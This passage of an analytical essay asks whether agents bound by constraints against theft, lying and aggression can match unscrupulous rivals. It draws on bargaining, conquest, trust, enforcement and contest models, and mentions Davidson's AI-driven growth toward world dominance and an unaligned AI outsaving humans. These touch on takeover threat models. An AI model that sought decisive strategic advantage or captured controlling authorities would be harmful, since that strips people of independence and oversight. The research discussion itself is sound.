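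This calculation relies on the kind of bargain the economist Ronald Coase described, though he didn't make the calculation himself. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. The farmer spends $10 to grow $12 worth of crops on a piece of land, so the land earns him $2. If the cattle would destroy $3 worth of those crops and the rancher has to pay for the damage, the rancher would rather pay the farmer anything under $3 to leave the land unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over $2.

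Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the size of a rancher's herd doesn't depend on whether he is legally responsible for the crops it destroys. In his example, adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays the $3. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, so keeping it costs him the same either way.

Medema (2020) gives a careful modern version of this result, known as the Coase theorem. If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, resources end up in an efficient use whoever owns them at first. That use is the same for every initial owner only if, roughly, moving wealth between people doesn't change which use is efficient and people can afford to pay what things are worth to them.

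The Coase theorem is only partly reassuring for constrained agents. It predicts that a buyer will end up with the same machine a thief would have taken, but the buyer has to pay for it. Coase could treat this as a mere change in the distribution of wealth because he was interested in total production, but in a contest for influence the two sides are competing over that distribution.

### When nobody can sell

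Some resources can't be bought. A general can't sell his soldiers' loyalty, and an agent who refuses to steal an election will presumably also refuse to buy one. Territory used to be easier to trade than it is now. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) notes that princes often bought, sold and partitioned land, and that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He thinks the rise of nationalism has made such deals harder for leaders to defend at home.

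People can sometimes share something they can't divide. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts instead of fighting over them. But when France and Prussia quarrelled over who should be king of Spain, probably nobody considered having the two candidates take turns.

A sale also requires clear ownership and a way to enforce the contract. Coase points out that people can't trade rights until someone has established who has them. Without a court above both parties, a seller may take the money and keep the goods, or a buyer may use what he has bought to demand more. A state that sells a mountain pass, for example, is easier to invade afterwards. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) discusses disputes of this kind, such as the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, and argues that they can end in war when they involve large, rapid shifts in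 power.

The owner must be able to consent. Animals, small children and people who haven't been born yet can't negotiate. If a company wants to use up a mineral that people will need in 200 years, it can put money aside for them, but it has to guess what they would have accepted. Sometimes the seller isn't the only person with a claim. Napoleon agreed to sell Louisiana, but neither he nor the American government asked the people who lived there.

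Finally, bargaining has to be cheap. Coase notes that a sale involves finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. If a factory's smoke affects thousands of people, doing all this may cost more than the deal is worth. Suppose a resource is worth 100 to a buyer and belongs to 100 people who each value their part at 0.1. The surplus is 90, but if each negotiation costs 1, the buyer would lose money by trying. Even if negotiating is free, the deal fails if the buyer needs every part and each owner holds out for more than 1.

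A buyer who can make the resource himself depends less on the owner. In Coase's example, the farmer will never pay more than $9 a year to keep the cattle off his land, because he could build a fence for that amount. A firm that can develop its own design for 60 will likewise never pay more than that for a licence, and it can still develop the design if the owner refuses to bargain.

### Whether conquest pays

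Conquest is the largest-scale form of taking, so how much an agent loses by refusing to do it depends on how much conquerors gain. Many liberal thinkers have believed that conquerors gain very little from modern societies, because the population resists and production collapses.

Peter Liberman challenged this view in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He studied the German occupations of western Europe in both world wars, the French occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–4, the Japanese empire and the Soviet sphere after 1945. He found that a ruthless occupier could extract a great deal from an industrial society. Industrial development gave the occupier more ways to coerce people and the people more reasons to collaborate. Liberman estimated that a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally, and he considered that estimate conservative.

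His accounts leave out the cost of the fighting and any sanctions outside countries impose, so they measure the value of having conquered a country, not the profit from deciding to invade it. He also found cases where occupation didn't pay even by this measure, for example because the territory was too undeveloped or the occupier didn't hold it long enough.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, argues that the gains from conquest have since fallen sharply in the most advanced countries. He reasons about how each of four changes in the way firms organise production around the world would affect a conqueror. His argument is hypothetical, since nobody had recently conquered such a country.

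Russia's occupation of southeastern Ukraine is a recent test, although the region is much less advanced than the countries Brooks had in mind. In *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine*, Kosenko and Liberman (2025) estimate that at most 5 million Ukrainians remain in the five regions that Russia has partly or wholly occupied, compared with 11.4 million before 2014. In 2023, Moscow's subsidies funded 90% of the budgets of the four regions other than Crimea. The occupied part of Donetsk produced about $3 billion in 2024, less than a fifth of what a similar share of the region produced in its last year under Ukrainian control. By early 2025, Russia had spent more than $200 billion on the war and lost at least 120,000 soldiers.

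Reliable data on the occupied regions is scarce, and Kosenko and Liberman treat their economic estimates as upper bounds. The wider Russian economy is also under strain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* that growth slowed to 0.6% in 2025.

In Donetsk, the owner lost more than five times the output that the conqueror gained. No price could satisfy both sides of such a transfer, because the gain G is smaller than the loss L. But a country that refuses to conquer territory on these terms gives up nothing, since the conquest costs far more than it earns. A constrained country loses more by refusing in the cases Liberman described in 1996, where the factories and workers survive and the occupier is willing to be brutal. To buy those factories, it would have to pay close to their full value.

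A country that competes for its share of world output may also gain when its rivals lose. Federle's *Price of War* uses data on 60 economies and on wars since 1870 to show that wars hurt the country where the fighting happens, other belligerents, and third countries. An aggressor that suffers less than everyone else could increase its share even if the war makes it poorer.

### Bargaining without an army

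Fearon's main argument seems to favour constrained agents. War is costly, so there should be some agreement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states are arguing over $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole amount. War is then worth $30 on average to each state, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

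In general, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to the two states, as fractions of the prize. If neither state likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B

The limits depend on what each side could win by fighting. Baliga and Sjostrom, quoting earlier work, explain that both sides would usually be better off if the expected loser paid the expected winner instead of fighting. The payment goes to the stronger side, whether or not it has any right to the money.

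A state that seems unwilling to fight can therefore expect worse terms. If A can make a final demand, it can ask for p + c_B, or $70 in the example, and B will barely accept. If B's leaders feel that war would cost them $40 instead of $20, A can demand $90. If A knows that B will never fight, even in self-defence, A can demand everything.

Fearon notes that states sometimes fight to avoid this kind of reputation. A small country such as Finland may fight a losing war against a much larger one to show that it is hard to subjugate. Constrained agents can do this too if their rules allow self-defence. A rule against aggression disadvantages them less than complete pacifism would, because they can still defend what they own.

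They are still at a disadvantage when they want something that belongs to someone else. *Annexation or Conquest?*, an economic study of empires, distinguishes conquest from uncoerced and coerced annexation. The Louisiana Purchase had elements of both kinds of annexation. Fearon reports that military threats made in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell.

A buyer who can threaten war can get a lower price. In the earlier example, a resource is worth 100 to the buyer and 10 to the owner, so a peaceful buyer who splits the surplus evenly pays 55 and gains 45. Suppose the buyer could attack instead, with a 50% chance of success and a loss of 20 to each side from the fighting. War would be worth 30 to him and −15 to the owner. If they split the gains from avoiding war evenly, the buyer pays only 27.5 and gains 72.5.

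The peaceful buyer gains more than a conqueror, who gains 30, but 38% less than a buyer who can threaten to use an army. Comparing trade only with war therefore understates how much the peaceful buyer gives up by refusing to use force, because threatening war and then accepting a good offer is also forbidden and is more profitable than fighting.

Bargaining can also fail completely, because each side may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise because it believed Japan was too weak to attack. The Japanese knew their own army better, but they couldn't prove its strength without giving away their plans. A buyer who has renounced force avoids some of these dangers, since the owner has no reason to fear an attack from him. But the owner may still ask for too much because he doesn't know what the resource is worth to the buyer.

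### Outgrowing everyone else

Unlike buying, growth doesn't require a seller. A country can increase its share of the world economy by building new factories faster than its rivals, without taking any of their factories. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could produce more than 99% of world output this way. He describes his conclusions as tentative. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

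Equal growth rates leave the odds unchanged, so Davidson's argument depends on growth that speeds up. If AI and robots can do all the work that people do, a country can invest its output in more workers, who produce more output, which pays for more workers. He notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. To illustrate his argument, he uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

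where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate proportional to its size. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and grows at 6% a year, while another starts at 40 and grows at 4%. After 15 years, their outputs are 600 and 100. After 16 and a half years they are 6,000 and about 118, so the larger economy has 98% of the total. Two months later the equation gives it an infinite output, so the equation can only describe a limited period.

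The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with each other, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. To avoid this, a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already do. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share alone, because Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the industrial revolution. Since a quarter share can't grow eightfold, the increase can be applied to America's odds of 1 to 3 instead, which gives a share of 73%, close to his estimate of about 70%.

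No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that everyone's output falls to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy later doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover.

Davidson takes more seriously the objection that other countries can copy new technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it. For example, American AI companies would earn a lot by advising German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales, stop spies and keep foreign engineers from taking American products apart. He thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort of this kind.

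One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks leaks would be easier to prevent if AIs did all the important research, because no human would know the secrets or be able to spy on the project. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a lead of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. But if improvements in AI software levelled off while factories still took years to multiply, other countries would have time to catch up.

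Davidson deliberately sets aside military intervention. Fearon's work suggests that this is a large omission, because a country about to become weak has a reason to fight before that happens. Suppose two countries compete for something worth 1 a year, and each values every year 10% less than the year before, so the whole future is worth 10. They are equally strong today, but from next year the growing country would have a 90% chance of winning any war. A war would reduce the declining country's payoff by 2.

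Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to the declining country. If it waits, a war next year will be worth less than nothing to it, so the growing country can demand everything from then on. Even if the growing country gives up its whole share this year, peace is worth only 1 to the declining country. The declining country would accept a promise of a fair division in future, but it can't trust the growing country to keep that promise after growing stronger. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

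Growth may therefore be a close substitute for conquest only for an agent that can also defend itself or make credible promises. A constrained bloc with 60% of world output could gain almost everything through growth, but so could an unscrupulous rival of the same size, at the expense of constrained countries and without breaking any of their rules.

Some people would object that growing this much wrongs others even if every step is legal. Countries that the leader has outgrown might be richer than they are today, but they would depend on its goodwill for their safety and independence. Davidson starts from Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which is one large enough to achieve complete world domination. He says that excluding other democracies from trade in order to dominate them would conflict with American commitments to freedom, justice and democracy.

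The usual reply, that nobody has a duty to trade or to grow more slowly, is more convincing as a defense of growth than of stopping others from copying. A country that builds better factories would benefit even if its rivals kept up. In Davidson's scenario, the country that blocks sales becomes poorer at first and gains only because other countries fall further behind. An agent whose constraints protect other people's independence, as well as their property, would have to reject that part of the plan and might end up with a much smaller lead.

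## Recovering the loss through prices, trust and enforcement

When buying and growing yield less than taking, a constrained competitor may be able to make up some of the difference by adjusting its prices, attracting partners who value its reliability, or joining others in penalising rivals who break the rules.

### Fixed fees and free ones

*Incentives and Ethics* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2019) models suppliers who care about both profit and the harm they do. In one example, a doctor decides how freely to prescribe opioids. Patients want quick relief and give too little weight to the side effects, so a cautious doctor loses some patients to a colleague who prescribes more freely.

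In an invented example of the model, two doctors share 120 patients equally, and patients dislike each extra step of caution as much as paying $1 more. For reasons of conscience, each doctor values the first step at about $3 per patient and each further step at 10 cents less than the one before, so the twentieth is worth about $1. If one doctor's offer becomes $1 less attractive, two of his patients switch to the other.

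If a regulator fixes the fee at $30 above cost, one more step of caution loses the doctor two patients and so costs him $60, or $1 for each of his 60 patients. He therefore stops after 20 steps. If stronger competition makes him lose four patients per step, each step costs him $2 per patient and he stops after ten. If he loses six, a step costs $3 per patient and he isn't cautious at all. A higher fee also makes him less cautious, because each lost patient then costs him more.

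When doctors set their own fees, more intense competition also lowers the fees. If a $1 cut attracts four patients, both doctors cut fees until they earn only $15 per patient. Losing four patients then costs a doctor $60, or $1 for each patient in the practice, so both still choose 20 steps of caution. If a $1 cut attracts six patients instead, profit falls to $10 per patient and they again choose 20 steps.

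The two effects cancel because a doctor who can change his fee can compensate patients directly. He takes one more step of caution, charges $1 less and keeps everyone. This costs him $1 per patient however many competitors he has. In general, a supplier chooses the level of ethical conduct a at which

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Here W′(a) is the social benefit per customer of slightly more ethical conduct, and α is the weight the supplier gives to that benefit. On the right are the extra cost of production, c′(a), and the price cut that customers need in compensation, φ′(a). The number of competitors doesn't appear. If prices are fixed and the suppliers are identical, the condition becomes

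αW′(a) − c′(a) = φ′(a) × η × (price − cost) / price

where η is the percentage of customers a supplier loses when its price rises by 1%. More competition raises η, so ethical conduct becomes more expensive. With free prices, η times the profit margin always equals one.

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023), the later version of the paper, calls this the irrelevance result and sets out three conditions for it. Prices must be free to move, and both suppliers' concern about harm and the cost of behaving ethically must be proportional to sales. It also covers customers who prefer ethical products. When prices are fixed, competition for these customers improves suppliers' conduct, because better conduct is then the only way to attract them.

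Dewatripont and Tirole cite an experiment by Bartling and colleagues in which sellers chose both a price and either a clean, expensive product or a cheap, polluting one. As the irrelevance result predicts, more competition did not make participants less concerned about the people the pollution affected.

### What the ethical supplier earns

The irrelevance result describes how suppliers behave, and it doesn't imply that ethical suppliers do as well as their rivals. An agent with an absolute side constraint behaves the same way under any amount of competition, so competition can affect only its profits. The table shows how much less a doctor in the example earns by following a rule that requires 20 steps of caution when the other doctor takes none.

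| Patients who switch per $1 | Payoff gap, fee fixed at $30 above cost | Payoff gap, doctors set their own fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 36% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% |

When doctors can set their own prices, the cautious doctor can charge less than his rival and keep patients he would otherwise lose. This recovers only part of the loss, and the gap still widens as competition intensifies.

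A doctor who cares about patients' outcomes, and not just about following a rule, would cut her fee further, because every patient she attracts is one her rival can't harm. Dewatripont and Tirole find that the more ethical of two suppliers charges less when suppliers set their own prices. In the simplest version of their model, with linear demand, her market share also rises as she becomes more ethical. When fees are fixed, the less ethical supplier has the larger share.

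A business can attract a larger share of customers without gaining a larger share of resources. In the example where two patients switch per dollar, a doctor with the conscience described above would attract 61% of the patients by charging about $3 less than her costs. She can't do that for long unless someone covers the loss.

The 2023 version adds that a supplier who has to break even can't keep cutting prices, so she has to give up some of her ethical conduct to keep her customers. In the example, her caution falls from 20 steps to 19 if two patients switch per dollar, to nine if six switch, and to one if 60 switch. Dewatripont and Tirole call this a race to the ethical bottom. When customers prefer unethical service and competition is intense, a single profit-seeking entrant can lower a whole market of non-profit suppliers to its own ethical standards.

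They cite research by Arnould and colleagues on American hospitals as evidence. Where non-profit hospitals faced more competition from for-profit ones, managers' pay and dismissals depended more on financial results, and donors gave less. This fits the prediction, but managers' pay is only an indirect measure of how hospitals treat patients.

Competition also has a less predictable effect on suppliers who value an ethical act in itself, regardless of how many customers it affects. If competition leaves fewer, larger firms, each has more to gain from cheating but the same scruple against it, so conduct gets worse. If new firms enter and divide the same customers, each has less to gain, so conduct improves. Neither change affects firms that wouldn't cheat for any gain.

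### Being worth trusting

Lower prices compensate customers for something they dislike about an ethical supplier. But many people prefer dealing with someone who won't cheat them, which can make honesty profitable. The philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known argument of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

Gauthier compares a straightforward maximiser, who breaks an agreement whenever she gains by it, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too but doesn't let known cheats exploit her. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and nobody would cooperate with straightforward maximisers. Straightforward maximisers would do better if dispositions were hidden. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning others can guess their dispositions better than chance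 but not with certainty.

Let the payoff be 1 for cheating a cooperator, 0 for being cheated, C for mutual cooperation and N for no cooperation, where C is greater than N. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a cheat manages to exploit one of them with probability q. Their expected payoffs are

constrained maximiser: N + rp(C − N) − (1 − r)qN

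straightforward maximiser: N + rq(1 − N)

The constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > (1 − N)/(C − N) + (1 − r)N / (r(C − N))

If C = 0.8, N = 0.4, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, and half the population is constrained, the left side is 3 and the right side is 2.5. Constrained maximisers then do better than cheats, expecting 0.48 rather than 0.46. If only a fifth of the population is constrained, the right side rises to 5.5. Constrained maximisers then expect 0.38 and cheats 0.42, because constrained maximisers meet too few others like themselves to make up for the times they are cheated.

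With these numbers, the two dispositions do equally well when 40% of people are constrained. If the more successful type spreads, the share of honest people rises when it starts above 40% and falls when it starts below. Trust therefore helps most where honest people are already common, unless they can find one another or get better at spotting cheats. Halving q to 0.1 would let honest people do better than cheats even if they made up only a fifth of the population.

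The obvious objection is that people can get the benefits of being trustworthy just by seeming so. If cheats learn to pass as honest so well that q rises to 0.6, then in a population that is half constrained their expected payoff is 0.58, while that of honest people is only 0.40. Gauthier answers that constrained maximisers must become good at detecting insincerity. But any particular group might lack that ability, or might be able to detect ordinary liars but not very good ones.

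A related objection is that an agent can benefit from acquiring a disposition even if acting on it later would not be rational. Someone who has already received the benefits of an agreement may have nothing left to gain by keeping it. Agents with real side constraints avoid this problem because they keep their promises whether or not they benefit. If others can see this, they have even more reason to trust such agents.

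Being trusted doesn't make up for the cost of every constraint. Gauthier's argument gives people a reason to treat potential partners well, but it doesn't extend to victims who have nothing to offer. A mining company that keeps its contracts may attract investors, but they may not care whether it also refuses to drive powerless villagers off their land. If they don't, the company's reputation for honest dealing won't help it recover the cost of refusing.

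### Frank's responsible firms

The economist Robert Frank applies similar reasoning to business in *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (2004). He describes five advantages that can help socially responsible firms survive in competitive markets. Their owners and managers can trust each other without expensive supervision. The firms can recruit better employees, and employees may accept lower pay for work they are proud of. Customers may be more loyal, and subcontractors may be more willing to rely on the firms.

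The advantage with subcontractors resembles the one Gauthier describes. A supplier that builds a machine to make parts for one buyer then depends on that buyer, because the machine has no other use. The supplier will ask for less protection in the contract, and perhaps a lower price, if it trusts the buyer not to demand a discount later.

The wage advantage depends on how much employees care about what their work does. Suppose a cancer charity and a cigarette company offer someone the same salary to write advertisements, and she prefers the charity. The cigarette company would have to pay her more to attract her, and the charity could pay her somewhat less and still keep her.

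Small wage differences can offset a substantial loss of profit. If a firm has sales of 100, pays 60 in wages and makes a profit of 10, refusing to mislead customers might cost it 3, nearly a third of its profit. Paying wages 5% lower than its competitors do would recover the whole loss. Dewatripont and Tirole assume in their model that workers and investors may accept less money from a more ethical firm.

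An ordinary honest firm may not get a discount that large, because the moral difference between a cancer charity and a cigarette brand is much greater than the difference between an honest insurance company and one that misleads its customers. Workers also have to know which insurer is the honest one.

Lower wages may also leave constrained agents no better off as a group. If the employees share the firm's values, each dollar the firm saves on pay is a dollar lost by other members of the group. The same applies when loyal customers pay higher prices. The group recovers its loss only if the money comes from outsiders, or if trust creates something new, such as a useful machine that nobody would otherwise have built.

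### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

Christiano ends *The strategy-stealing assumption* by remarking that a large coalition of humans doesn't have to copy a minority's strategies, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. This kind of enforcement narrows the payoff gap by making the forbidden strategy less profitable, without changing the permissible one.

If theft is worth 100 and the best permissible strategy is worth 80, the payoff gap is 20%. A penalty F that a thief pays with probability d lowers the expected value of theft to 100 − dF, so the gap closes when dF = 20. The penalty therefore has to be larger when thieves are less likely to be caught.

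| Chance of being caught | Penalty that closes the gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 5% | 400 |
| 1% | 2,000 |

Fines can't exceed what the thief owns. If he has only 150, a 5% chance of losing everything lowers the value of theft by 7.5, and theft still pays more than the alternative. Prison or exclusion from future trade can add to the penalty. But if one successful theft would make a rival strong enough to defy the police, he faces no penalty for it, however severe the law is.

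Even a majority strong enough to enforce its rules may not organise to do so. Suppose a rival's thefts cost 99 groups a total of 10, or about 0.1 each, while catching the rival costs 5. The groups would gain by sharing the expense, but none would pay 5 alone to save 0.1. They need something like a tax, or an agreement that penalises groups that don't contribute.

Christiano also suggests that if an unaligned AI gains an advantage by saving more than humans do, a majority could tax savers to reclaim it. Such a tax would reduce the advantage without anyone having to prove wrongdoing. It would also fall on patient humans, for whom saving more is one way to compensate for a constraint.

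### Enforcement within the rules

Enforcement can look like the acts that constrained agents refuse to commit. A fine takes property without consent, prison requires force, and a law that announces a punishment in advance is a kind of threat. An agent that rejects all coercion can't use any of these methods.

Most versions of the constraints are narrower. A rule against aggression usually permits force against an aggressor, and Lazar's account of self-defence gives less weight to the interests of someone who attacks without justification. On such a view, a court may take back stolen goods and add a fine, and may announce this beforehand, but it may not punish the thief's children, even if that would deter him more effectively.

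Firms can punish a cheat without coercion by refusing to deal with him, warning others about him or buying from someone else. If cheating gains him 20 once but costs him trade worth 5 a year, he is worse off after the fourth year. This works only if he needs the trade, so it fails against a rival that can produce everything for itself.

Keeping the rules makes enforcement less effective in other ways. An investigator who refuses to lie can't work undercover, and a court that refuses to convict on weak evidence will release some guilty people. If these restrictions cut the chance of catching a thief from 20% to 10%, the penalty needed to close the gap in the example rises from 100 to 200.

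Relaxing the standard of evidence would harm innocent people instead. Suppose a test for cheating flags 90% of cheats and 2% of honest firms. Among 99 honest firms and one cheat, it will flag on average about two honest firms and 0.9 cheats, so more than two thirds of the flagged firms are innocent. If a majority punished every flagged firm, it would do more injustice than the cheat, unless the cheat's offence was much worse than the punishment.

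### How much control is too much

Penalties work only if the rival might choose to behave differently. In his talk on whether good values can survive competition, Carlsmith considers rivals whose values give them an advantage, such as "locusts" that value growing and consuming resources for their own sake. He says the classic answer is to prevent such agents from arising or from growing strong enough to be dangerous. This might require bans on creating them and limits on reproduction, economic growth, technology, military power or the settlement of space.

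Carlsmith repeatedly calls this degree of control "scary". He compares it to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Those who favour control tend to imagine the version they prefer, but they might get totalitarian rule, incompetence or a society where nothing new can develop. His milder examples are guilds and monopolies, which suppress newcomers to protect themselves.

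He also doubts whether it would work. The authorities would have to foresee dangerous competitors, prevent conflicts among themselves and keep their own values from drifting, while still leaving people room to learn and change. A society that limits its own growth may also be weaker than outsiders that don't limit theirs. When an audience member raised this problem about alien civilisations, Carlsmith agreed that such a society would lose to fully developed power-maximisers, though he guesses there may be no aliens near enough to matter.

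Despite these worries, Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locust-like values. Another audience member said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do when they place targeted limits on capitalism. Carlsmith replied that his first answer doesn't depart much from that, and that the difficulty is finding the right mix of control and freedom.

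Limits on acts are easier to reconcile with side constraints than limits on kinds of agents. A law against theft punishes people only if they steal or try to, but a ban on agents who might outcompete everyone restricts them before they have wronged anybody. The case for such a ban is strongest when a single successful violation would be irreversible, because punishment would come too late.

An authority able to stop every dangerous competitor would be the most valuable target for an unscrupulous rival. Seizing it by bribery, deception or force would be a new forbidden strategy with an enormous payoff, and constrained agents would have no permissible way to match it. Dividing the authority among several bodies that can check one another makes it harder to capture but slower to act against a fast-moving rival.

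## Offence dominance and first-mover windows

Lower prices, a good reputation and legal penalties all take time to work, so they do little to stop a rival who can win everything at once. A rival may be able to do this if a slight advantage decides the whole contest, or if whoever acts first leaves nobody able to respond. A forbidden strategy is least likely to have a permissible substitute under these conditions.

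### Decisiveness

Economists often model contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced to study lobbying. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the same idea covers wars, lawsuits, elections and rivalry between siblings. If two sides put in efforts C₁ and C₂, the odds between them are

p₁ / p₂ = (C₁ / C₂)^m

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' shares of the prize, or their chances of winning all of it. The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is.

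Suppose two sides have equal resources, but one refuses to lie or attack, which makes its effort 10% less effective. Its odds of winning are then 0.9^m.

| Decisiveness (m) | Constrained side's share | How far it falls short of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.7% | 5% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 10% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 41% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 88% |

A small handicap in effort can therefore cause a very large payoff gap. If the prize is indivisible, the second column shows chances of winning rather than shares, and a side with a 10.8% chance will usually get nothing. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty. Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's equations of combat assume the stronger side is certain to win.

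High decisiveness also makes recovery easier. The constrained side can restore even odds with 11% more effort, whatever the value of m, and a higher m increases the advantage it gains from any effort beyond that.

Acting together matters most when the constrained agents are a large majority. Suppose a rival with 1% of all resources faces 99 groups of its own size, each 10% less effective than the rival. If the groups compete separately in a very decisive contest (m = 50), the rival can expect 66% of the prize. If they pool their efforts, they have 89 times the rival's effective effort, and the rival's chance of winning is negligible even with m = 5. A decisive contest is dangerous for constrained agents who are no stronger than their rival or can't act together.

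### When coexistence breaks down

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer asked how long rivals can coexist when no authority enforces rules and each divides its resources between production and fighting. He found that their coexistence lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone earns enough to survive. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts the limit on decisiveness in Hirshleifer's model at m = 1.

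A simplified calculation shows why m = 1 is the critical value. Suppose two sides repeatedly fight over everything they own, and each commits the same fraction of its holdings every time. Each fight then raises the odds to the power m. If one side starts with 60%, its odds are 1.5 to 1. With m = 0.5, the odds shrink to 1.22 and then 1.11, so the sides become more equal. With m = 2, the odds grow to 2.25, 5.1 and 25.6, and the weaker side soon has almost nothing.

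If one of two equal sides has the 10% handicap, its share settles at 47.4% with m = 0.5 and at 39.6% with m = 0.8. With m = 1, its odds instead fall by a tenth in every fight, so the loss compounds. With m = 2, its share falls to 4% after four fights and 0.15% after five, but if it had started with more than about 55% of the resources, it would have won everything despite the handicap.

Hausken treats each side as a group whose members would rather let others do the fighting. Unlike Hirshleifer, he finds that coexistence is then stable even when decisiveness, m, is above one, although high decisiveness makes it easier to upset. Papazyan (2026) studies how power accumulates over time in a related model, which may end in a dictator, a group of equally powerful oligarchs or equal power for all.

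Tullock's formula leaves a side that doesn't fight with nothing, however little its rival spends. Hirshleifer considers this unrealistic where there are refuges, information is poor or the winner gets tired. He proposes an alternative in which the result depends on the difference between the two efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it less does best by not fighting, and still keeps 6.7% of the prize. Peace between two unarmed sides is also possible under this formula, but not under Tullock's, where the slightest effort would raise either side's share from half to everything.

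### Attack and defence

Offence dominance is an advantage of attacking over defending, unlike decisiveness, which affects both sides in the same way. We can add offence dominance to Tullock's formula by multiplying the attacker's effort by a factor b, which is above one when attacking is easier than defending.

Suppose two equal forces fight and b is 1/3, loosely following the military rule of thumb that attackers need three times as many troops to break through at a given point. With m = 5, the attacker has a 0.4% chance of winning. If b is 3 instead, the chance is 99.6%. With decisiveness this high, an agent that refuses to attack gives up almost nothing when defence is easier (b = 1/3), but can lose nearly everything to a less scrupulous rival when attack is easier (b = 3).

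The political scientist Robert Jervis made the balance between offence and defence central to the study of war. The security dilemma is that measures a state takes for its own safety can make other states less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that states cooperate more easily when defence has the advantage and when they can tell each other's defensive forces from offensive ones.

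In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note that Jervis described two kinds of offensive advantage. In the first, money spent on attacking achieves more than money spent on defending, which corresponds to a high b. In the second, whoever moves first gains an advantage, which can happen even if b is low.

Van Evera says that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so he uses "offense dominant" for periods when attacking is easier than usual. This favours constrained agents, but an attacker may still win by choosing where to fight.

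Garfinkel and Dafoe model this advantage with a border that an army can cross at ten points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. One unit is the largest force that can be used effectively at a single point, and each defending unit stops two attacking ones. In their model of cyberattacks, both sides search at random for a system's ten flaws, and the attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender hasn't found. The table shows how well the attacker does when both sides invest equally.

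| Invested by each side | Units that break through the border | Usable flaws the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

More investment helps the attacker at first, who can exploit gaps in the defence, but eventually the defender closes them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of France's Maginot Line. The French didn't extend their fortifications along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan took advantage of this gap.

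Similarly, before the Normandy landings, the Allies deceived the German army about where they would land, which forced it to defend many places at once. An attacker that refused to lie would have faced stronger defences on the beaches, so a rule against lying can disadvantage even an agent that is willing to fight.

Investment may never favour the defender if the defender can't cover every line of attack. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and stops 80% of them. If 10 missiles come, two get through, and if 100 come, 20 do. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with enough interceptors to close the gaps, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

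Making attacks easier can leave states in general better off. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) finds that states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter attacks. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be shorter and less destructive. A state that never attacks first benefits little from this, because it is always the one attacked in these short wars.

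### The duel

Even without offence dominance, copying a rival fails if the rival's move removes the chance to reply. A comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption* illustrates this with two cowboys in a duel. Bob plans to copy whatever Fred does, but Fred shoots him before he can draw. Bob learns too late that he needed to copy Fred's strategy of shooting first. He would lose even if he were as fast as Fred, because he waits for Fred to act.

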